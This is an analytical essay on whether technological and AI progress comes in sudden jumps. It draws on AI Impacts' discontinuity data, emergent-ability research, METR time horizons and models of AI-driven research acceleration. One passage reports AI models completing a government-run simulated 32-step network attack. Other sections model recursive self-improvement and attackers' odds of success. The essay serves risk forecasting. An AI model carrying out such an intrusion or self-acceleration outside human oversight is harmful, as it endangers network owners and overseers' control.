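In 1858, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* compared her with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The substitution seems fair, because three years earlier the world's largest ship had been only slightly bigger than the largest warship. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years early in weight.

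However, warships had been growing faster than an exponential. Their tonnage fits a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The researcher chooses the constants c and d to fit the data. The expression in the inner brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship size becomes infinite. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any given size by 1869, so one that appears in 1858 can't be more than eleven years early. AI Impacts finds a jump of exactly this size for the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage on this curve. For its weight, the jump is 13 years.

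The hyperbola fit the past well but failed as a forecast. It predicted infinitely large ships in 1869, yet no ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, uses that interval to put the jump in length at 41 years. The ship also looks less extraordinary when measured by length than by volume, because she was not quite twice as long as her predecessors, and doubling every dimension of a ship multiplies its volume by eight.

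The same ship was therefore 400, 41 or 11 years early, depending on the measure and the curve. Sempere found a similar problem in record times for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. One reason to prefer the second method here is that a straight-line trend would soon have given negative journey times.

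AI Impacts normally fits only straight lines and exponentials to past progress. The rule is crude, but without one like it, a researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a curve that passes through it. Nuclear weapons are a jump relative to every curve the group tried, so they are much stronger evidence than the *Great Eastern*. The ship was also a commercial failure. Its holds were never full, and after years of losses its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

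### Trends without a jump

The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in 18 of the 38 trends. One of these was computer chess, where progress was so smooth, by Grace's account, that a point only four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. Another was image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network celebrated for its advance in labelling photographs in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend consisted of just two years of contest results, so this is weak evidence either way. In telecommunications, where the record is far longer, the product of capacity and distance rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

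Penicillin did not produce a jump in progress against syphilis, as measured by American deaths. Deaths fell steeply around the time it arrived, but the fastest fall slightly predates its wide use, and doctors already had a fairly effective drug. Penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

A trend can also speed up dramatically without a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until jet-propelled cars appeared, and then by 164 miles an hour each year. No single point in this burst was ten years early when measured against the average pace of the whole record. The 90-fold acceleration therefore counts as "no jump", even though forecasts based on the old rate would have been far too low.

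### Steps in ordinary products

Researchers who study products over shorter periods tend to find many steps in performance. Sood and Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to rise in steps separated by periods of little improvement, rather than along the single S-shaped curve often shown in textbooks.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for the same pattern in 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked roughly the best 1 percent of products on sale. They counted a year as a substantial advance if this leading level rose by more than about 26 percent, and they treated consecutive years of advance as one episode. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8 percent)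 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the gain on average.

This is good evidence that leading products improve in bursts, but weaker evidence that anything special causes the bursts. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 percent. If advances arrived at random at that rate, the year after an advance would bring another only 11 percent of the time, so about 89 percent of episodes would last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong say they have not yet compared their results with a model of rare random events, and they warn that gaps in the catalogue can make several years of improvement look like one.

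They then tried to forecast the advances. One model used only the history of the leading products. A second also used 20 facts about the market, including how many products were on sale, how the listings were divided among manufacturers and how typical products were changing. The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the second model gave an advance a 30 to 40 percent chance, one followed only 10 percent of the time. The catalogues contain no prices or sales figures, so better market data might still help. For now, someone watching these products can expect progress to come in steps but can't easily predict the year of the next one.

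Steps of this kind are compatible with AI Impacts' finding that century-sized jumps are rare, because they are far smaller. A component that stays the same for two years and improves by 26 percent every third year gains about 8 percent a year over the long run. Each new model delivers three years of progress after three years, so AI Impacts' method would count the jump as zero. To jump by a century, a new model would have to be more than 2,000 times as good as the last.

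Small steps still affect how much warning people get. If a threshold lies 20 percent above the best component on sale, a buyer may see no improvement for two years and then find that the next model has passed the threshold. The buyer could have used the long-run trend to predict the crossing to within a few years, which is precise enough for only some precautions.

### What base rate follows?

AI Impacts describes the base rate of large jumps as low, although Grace wrote after the count was finished that they were more common than she had thought. Some have argued for a lower figure and others for a higher one.

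Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argue that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. They think that apparent jumps in fast-improving fields may come from missing data, since ordinary progress over several unrecorded years can look like one leap. Missing data probably explains some of AI Impacts' 88 jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to have arrived more than a thousand years early, and the group suspects that it doesn't know about the machines that came before them. But missing data can't explain the atomic bomb, because AI Impacts checked that no earlier explosive came close.

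In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem and argued for a higher figure. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which is 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

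Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but its measurements are much looser, and readers disputed some of the cases. Sempere counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible, as a probable big jump. Commenters on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* objected that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after its invention.

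An AI Impacts investigator checked Sempere's guess against the group's earlier case studies. The group had already studied seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and had confirmed large, robust jumps in three. If the same share of all twelve held up, about 10 percent of technologies would have made such jumps, which is close to Sempere's own estimate. But seven cases is a very small sample. The investigator also pointed out that Sempere's categories vary in breadth, from robotics to condoms. Progress in a broad field can be measured in many ways, so the field may well show a jump on at least one measure even if jumps are rare on each.

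Much of the remaining disagreement is about which question to ask. In the same conversation, one participant accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but put the chance of a jump at one particular moment in the development of AI far below 5 percent, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong. These estimates are compatible because they cover different periods. Sempere estimated that a technology which does jump has about a 1 percent chance of doing so in any given year. Combined with a 10 percent chance that a technology is of this kind, this gives 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent in a decade.

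A 1 percent chance of a century-sized jump per decade seems a sensible starting point for a single technology about which a forecaster knows nothing else. The estimate should be a good deal higher if there is a specific reason to expect a jump, such as a new source of energy or a barrier that is about to fall. It is also much too low for someone worried about technology in general. If a hundred independent measures each have a 0.1 percent chance a year, one of them will jump that far about once a decade. Six of AI Impacts' ten events happened in the twentieth century, in a collection of only 38 trends.

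A commenter on Sempere's essay rejected the whole exercise, arguing that almost anything turns out to have been continuous if you dig enough in the archives. The commenter thought it mattered little that a few specialists could have watched a number rise if everyone else was taken by surprise, and that it would be better to ask how the growth of large ships looked to the Aztecs or to Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He counted wartime radar as a big jump, even though it went through many versions, because it improved so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

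This is a good objection when it comes to warning, since a trend helps only the people watching it. But surprise would not work as a way to count jumps, because nearly every invention surprises somebody.

### What nobody has counted

None of these collections shows how often the harm from a technology jumps. AI Impacts' trends are mostly speeds, sizes, temperatures and other measures of performance. Only the syphilis trend measures deaths, and there the technology was saving people. Sempere judged how abruptly technologies improved, and M'Hamdi and Jeong studied the specifications of electronic parts.

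Jumps in capability are a poor measure of jumps in harm. The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, raised the altitude record from about 1 mile to 25, but it fired a small payload and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Harm can also jump after a small improvement in capability. If shells can almost penetrate a fortress's walls, a 7 percent improvement can get them through. AI Impacts would not count that improvement as a jump, and M'Hamdi and Jeong would not count it as a substantial advance.

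## Has progress in AI been smooth or sudden?

Chess programs and image recognition systems improved without a large jump, but each does only a narrow task. Today's AI systems can do many kinds of work, and researchers give most new ones the same tests, so there is plenty of evidence about how they improve, but it is mixed. Broad averages of AI ability have risen fairly steadily since 2024, while scores on some single tests have gone from near zero to over 50% within months. The debate over which measure to trust began with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

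### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of "emergent" abilities, which large models had and smaller ones lacked. Scores on these tasks stay near the level of random guessing while models grow many times larger, and then climb. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) did much better. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing until developers used 30 to 50 times as much computation to train them.

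Experts have also misjudged why AI was not improving at a task. Even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that redesign because it was much larger.

These jumps happen as models get larger, which is different from a jump over time. Google trained one version of PaLM that failed the test and another, with about ten times the computation, that passed it, and nobody saw what happened in between. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, so even if an ability appeared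 abruptly somewhere in the gap, a forecaster who knew where to look would have misjudged its arrival by at most that long.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in AI models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test often gives credit only if every digit is right. A model can get steadily better at single digits while its score stays near zero, just as a project with many steps rarely succeeds until each step is nearly certain. When they scored the same models with measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three accepted that some genuine jumps could exist.

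Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability each model gave to the correct answer improved even at model sizes where the score was flat. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests. They also couldn't tell from the smooth measure at what size the score would start to rise.

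Later results support both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave partial credit on two multiple-choice exams, but scores stayed flat until the model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting point. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even on a measure without a pass mark. The average over many such models could rise smoothly even though each model either learned the skill or didn't.

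All-or-nothing scoring explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), judged that large jumps in general capability are rare. Particular skills can still improve suddenly without causing such a jump, because general capability is an average over many tasks, and models master different tasks at different sizes. Tractors likewise spread gradually across American farms because farms bought them in different years.

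### When the harm is all-or-nothing

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the scoring effect with a simple formula. Let s be the size of a model and z its underlying skill, with

z = a log s + b

and suppose that the model passes a test when z is above some level τ. As the model grows, z rises smoothly, but the result switches from fail to pass at a single size.

All-or-nothing scoring distorts the picture of how models learn, but it may be the most accurate measure of danger when a harm requires getting everything right. A forged passport with nine correct details out of ten, for example, doesn't get anyone across a border. A smooth score, which gives partial credit, measures how far a model is from being able to cause such a harm.

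So the work of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gives a reason to hope that people can see dangers from AI coming, though it doesn't show that those dangers will grow smoothly. Someone who tracks z can forecast the switch only if they also know τ, and the six tasks that Wei and colleagues checked show that a smooth measure alone may not reveal the switch.

But many harms aren't all-or-nothing. A fraudster whose letters convince twice as many people steals roughly twice as much, so partial credit is the right way to score that skill. It makes sense to choose scoring that suits the harm, and to record partial progress as well where only complete success does damage.

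### A 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results in April and May 2026 from a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. One model completed 16 steps on average. A later model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of that model did so in 6 of 10.

If the steps were equally hard and independent, the rule for chains would give the success rate per step, p:

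p³² = 0.3 gives p ≈ 0.963

p³² = 0.6 gives p ≈ 0.984

Raising the success rate per step by two percentage points would have doubled the number of completed attacks. If a run ends at the first failure, the earlier model's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step, and a model with that rate should complete about one run in five. By this estimate, a model that gets halfway on average would need to raise its success rate per step by only three percentage points to finish most runs.

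But the steps of a real project are rarely equally hard. Suppose the model was certain to complete 31 of them and only one was hard. Then its success rate at the hard step rose from 30 percent to 60, a big improvement in one skill rather than a slight improvement in all of them. The completion rates can't distinguish these two explanations, which lead to different forecasts. If one step is the obstacle, a single new technique could raise the completion rate from 60 percent to nearly 100. Records of where the failed runs stopped would help distinguish them, because failures would cluster at the hard step if there is one.

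The steps may also not be independent, since an early mistake can ruin later steps and a model may retry a failed step. In either case, 96 and 98 percent aren't the success rates of any actual step.

Ten runs per version is also a small sample. A model that completes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine successes about 18 percent of the time. The results show clearly that models can now complete the whole simulation, but they are weak evidence about how much better the newer version is.

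### Broad measures and single tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. To show how much a point means, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

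Progress on a single test can look sudden. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. By early September, it had risen to 62.7 percent on comparable terms.

This could have happened without a sudden jump in September or any other month. A score of 0.5 percent is odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7 percent is odds of about 1.7 to 1. If the odds tripled every month, the score would go from 0.5 percent to 1.5, 4, 12, 29 and 55, and would pass 62.7 percent before the end of the sixth month. The odds would improve very fast and at a constant rate, but the raw percentages would show little change for two months and then a surge.

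People who write new tests also tend to choose problems that current models fail, so that the test will stay useful for a while. Scores on most new tests therefore start near the bottom of the scale, where progress is hard to see. ARC-AGI-3 had no results before March, so there is no earlier rate of progress from which to calculate how many years' worth a jump represents.

Measuring jumps in years can also miss large ones when a field moves this fast. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, which is about 150 points on Epoch's index, or more than nine times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A model that arrived two years early would be a shock, but a count like AI Impacts' would leave it out.

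A broad index is a better guide than any single test to whether AI in general will surprise people. With hundreds of tests in use, some score is always rising sharply, and people who point to one dramatic result have usually picked it because it was dramatic. But the average can be almost irrelevant to a particular danger. That danger may depend on three or four abilities, and a test of those abilities will give better warning than an index that mixes them with everything else.

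Broad measures can also seem to speed up when none of their parts has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Even if both companies keep growing at those rates, the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

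### How long a task can AI complete?

One of the best-known trends in AI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

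Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Over that period, the horizon doubled about every five months.

The figure for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months before, and many people took this as a sign of acceleration. METR was much more cautious, since its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, which fit anything from no progress over GPT-5.2 to an elevenfold gain. The upper limit was hard to estimate because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, at the upper edge of METR's range, where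 METR warns that measurements are noisy. METR's tasks had become too easy to show clearly whether the trend had changed.

METR also lists ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score all of them. None involves other people or other AI systems, few require the careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this list and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about how AI will affect the world. That goes too far, because every model faces the same kind of task and the later ones plainly do better. But each difference makes real work harder than the test, and most of them would also apply to a serious crime, since criminals face opponents and their mistakes can have severe consequences.

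The choice of a 50 percent success rate matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The first figure would be about three times the second if a model made errors at a constant rate, but it was nearly eleven times as large, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar. He is right for an employer who needs dependable work, but his objection is less reassuring about harm, because 50 percent is a high success rate for someone who can try again.

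Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the tasks AI completes in real research are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's test trend imply. The length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period, but this kind of evidence could show whether a smooth trend on tests carries over to ordinary work.

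### Arguments that AI will jump

Past trends would be a poor guide if AI were special in some way. Around 2018, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that progress will jump near the arrival of human-level AI. The group found none of them convincing, but it considers the question open.

One argument for sudden progress is that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built cities and visited the Moon, so a small improvement near the human level may bring enormous returns. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than city-building, and that early humans weren't obviously far ahead of other apes on that measure. Engineers who aim directly at useful work should be able to build systems that do it somewhat worse than people, and would build those first. Much of human success may also come from language, which lets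 people share what they learn. The many useful but unreliable chatbots released since then fit this reply well.

A related argument is that human brains are mostly just bigger than other primates' brains, so more hardware should bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that if this were true, developers would already be using as much hardware as they could get. Developers have since come close to doing that, and computing power has grown steadily as a result.

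Others suspect that intelligence depends on one simple idea, and that progress will leap when somebody finds it. AI Impacts points out that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Anyone making this argument therefore needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions. Researchers may also already have the idea, in which case most of the remaining work is adding hardware and making adjustments, which has so far been gradual.

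AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with a single method, may have been a jump in how many games one system could play well. AI Impacts had not investigated the case, and it doubted that anyone had tried hard to improve that measure before. A jump on a measure that nobody has tried hard to improve is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

Copying seems a stronger reason to expect sudden progress, but it can only make an existing jump larger. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one can immediately run a huge number of copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of that time. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. Millions of people can install it on the first day, but each copy replaces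 a player that was only slightly worse.

This is convincing about average ability, but less so about a harm with a threshold, because the old model may be below the threshold and the slightly better new one above it. In that case, every user who updates crosses the threshold on the same day.

The group said it would be less doubtful about feedback loops, in which AI improves AI, if someone produced a quantitative model that pointed to very fast growth. Several researchers have since tried to produce one.

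### AI that speeds up AI research

Forethought, a research organisation, begins with a simple case in which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and the number of computer chips is fixed, so only the software can improve. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. But the easy discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling takes more papers, and the pace of progress depends on how many more.

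| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. If it requires only 1.5 times as many, the growing workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality physical limits or something else would prevent that.

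Forethought summarises this with r, the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below. As in an epidemic or a chain reaction, a small change in r near one greatly changes the outcome.

Estimates of r are rough. For image recognition, Forethought cited a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its best guess for AI software overall was 1 to 4, but it lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and some of their discoveries may have depended on it. Training a new model can also take months, which would delay the loop. Forethought considered an explosion at least fairly likely under these conditions but was not confident.

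Even a loop that is slowing down could be alarming for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months.

Cunningham and colleagues ask what is happening now, while people still do much of the research. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

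return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better software on AI ability > 1

The return to research is essentially Forethought's r. They set it at one because the efficiency of AI software and the resources spent improving it both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of software on ability at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. With a return of one, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, so each 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

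To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI. Spread over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself. They also think the engineers probably exaggerated. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

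The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, assumed here to be 1. Across Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, the required effect falls from about 31 percent per point to 8 percent. If the return were 2, an effect of 9 percent would be enough. The margin disappears within the range of reasonable estimates, so it should offer little reassurance.

Direct tests suggest a weaker loop. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 a run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while METR estimates that people spend around $2,500 for each 1 percent. However, it is hard to improve a program that has already been optimized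 so much, and newer models may do better.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve, and half from a process that it can't. If AI made the first process free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency would only have doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think AI progress may speed up first in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and only later elsewhere.

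The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 after eleven weeks of work at the company. The Indian Express quotes its main figure in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

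This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. The speedup is a change in the rate of progress, not a jump in the strict sense. Two years' progress in one year puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, and that gain was spread across several models.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. METR thinks the true speed-up in well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less established source, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model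 made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gives this very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

Outsiders can't check much of the report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement.

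Whether the past year looks like a step or a faster trend depends partly on which models people can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change. With the unreleased models included, the points look like a faster trend. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, so its staff had months of warning that outsiders could not have got from the published scores.

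## Why can one success outweigh many failures?

Once a dangerous capability exists, the number of attempts to use it matters, however much warning people had. The best-known statement of this problem comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people and injured 34, but Thatcher was unhurt. As McIntyre (2024) recounts in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, the group claimed responsibility later that day and told the government that "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always".

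The IRA assumed that one success, killing Thatcher, would be enough to make Britain leave Northern Ireland. But it had already killed Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen, in 1979, and according to McIntyre, his death only hardened Thatcher's attitude. An assassin had also killed a prime minister in 1812, and the British state carried on. So it matters what loss a single success would cause. Even if the bomb had killed Thatcher, British rule in Northern Ireland would probably have continued.

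The statement also leaves out the risks to attackers, some of whom the police catch. Its arithmetic is correct apart from these omissions.

### Many small chances

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

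If p is 0.001, the chance is about 10 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000.

If a thousand independent attempts each have a one in a thousand chance of success, they produce one success on average, but they can also all fail. There is a 37 percent chance of no success, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more. The average is still one because the cases with several successes offset the cases with none.

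A defender must stop every attempt, just as every step of some long projects must succeed, so a success rate that would be excellent in most jobs can be inadequate here. A defender who stops 99.9 percent of attempts has at least an even chance of stopping them all only if there are no more than 692. To keep the total risk from 1,000 attempts down to 1 percent, the defender can let through only about one attempt in 100,000.

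### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, and the answer changes a lot if they aren't. Suppose all the attackers face the same obstacle, such as an ingredient that nobody can buy. There is a 10 percent chance that the obstacle is weaker than it looks, in which case each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. Otherwise success is impossible. The average p is still 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

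| Number of attempts | Chance of a success if attempts are independent | Chance of a success if they share the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

If every attempt faces the same obstacle, the risk can never exceed 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the obstacle makes them all fail. After the first few hundred attempts, further ones add almost nothing to the risk.

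The obstacle therefore matters much more than the number of attackers. If the police halve the number of attempts from 1,000 to 500, the risk falls from 63 percent to 39 percent when the attempts are independent, but stays at about 10 percent when they share the obstacle. Halving the chance that the shared obstacle is weak cuts the risk from about 10 percent to 5 percent. If someone removes the obstacle, so that every attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of the 1,000 is almost certain to succeed.

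Both cases produce an average of one success per 1,000 attempts. With the shared obstacle, the successes come about ten at a time, in the one time in ten that the obstacle is weak. For a harm that adds up, such as theft, the expected total is the same either way. If the first success does all the damage, the defender is better off when the attempts share an obstacle, because the later successes add no damage.

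Attempts can also be more dangerous when they aren't independent. If a safe has 1,000 possible combinations, a burglar who never repeats one is certain to open it within 1,000 tries, though each try has an average chance of 0.001, as before. A burglar who guessed at random each time, without remembering earlier guesses, would have only a 63 percent chance. Attackers who learn from each other's failures are more like the first burglar, so the probability calculated for independent attempts isn't an upper limit.

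### A few events that do most of the damage

Successes differ in how much damage they do, although we have treated them as equal so far. For some kinds of harm, the differences are so large that one event can outweigh hundreds of others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 2,750 people in New York. The next deadliest terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

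Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether an attack as large as that of 2001 was a freak. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 had killed at least ten people. Among those 994, the chance that an attack killed at least x people roughly followed a power law:

chance = (x / 10)^−1.4

On this curve, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times as rare. That is a slow decline. If adult heights followed the same curve from a minimum of 1.5 metres, about one adult in 25 would be taller than 15 metres. An attack that kills at least 2,749 people has a chance of about 1 in 2,600, and the formula for repeated attempts then gives

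1 − (1 − 1/2,600)⁹⁹⁴ ≈ 32 percent

An "attempt" here is an attack that kills at least ten people, and a "success" is an enormous one. Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data before fitting the curve so that it would not inflate their estimates. They also resampled the data thousands of times and tried two other types of curve that decline faster. Their estimates of the chance of at least one such enormous attack in those forty years ranged from 11 to 35 percent, so it was unlikely, but not extremely so.

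A power law of this kind also implies that the deadliest 1 percent of these attacks cause about 27 percent of the deaths, and the deadliest 10 percent cause about half. Someone who studied only typical attacks would know little about most of the danger.

Clauset and Woodard then used the power law to forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one in 2001 occurring between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 12 percent if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, 46 percent if there were 2,000, and 94 percent if there were 10,000. They concluded that the risk was unlikely to fall much unless the total number of attacks fell.

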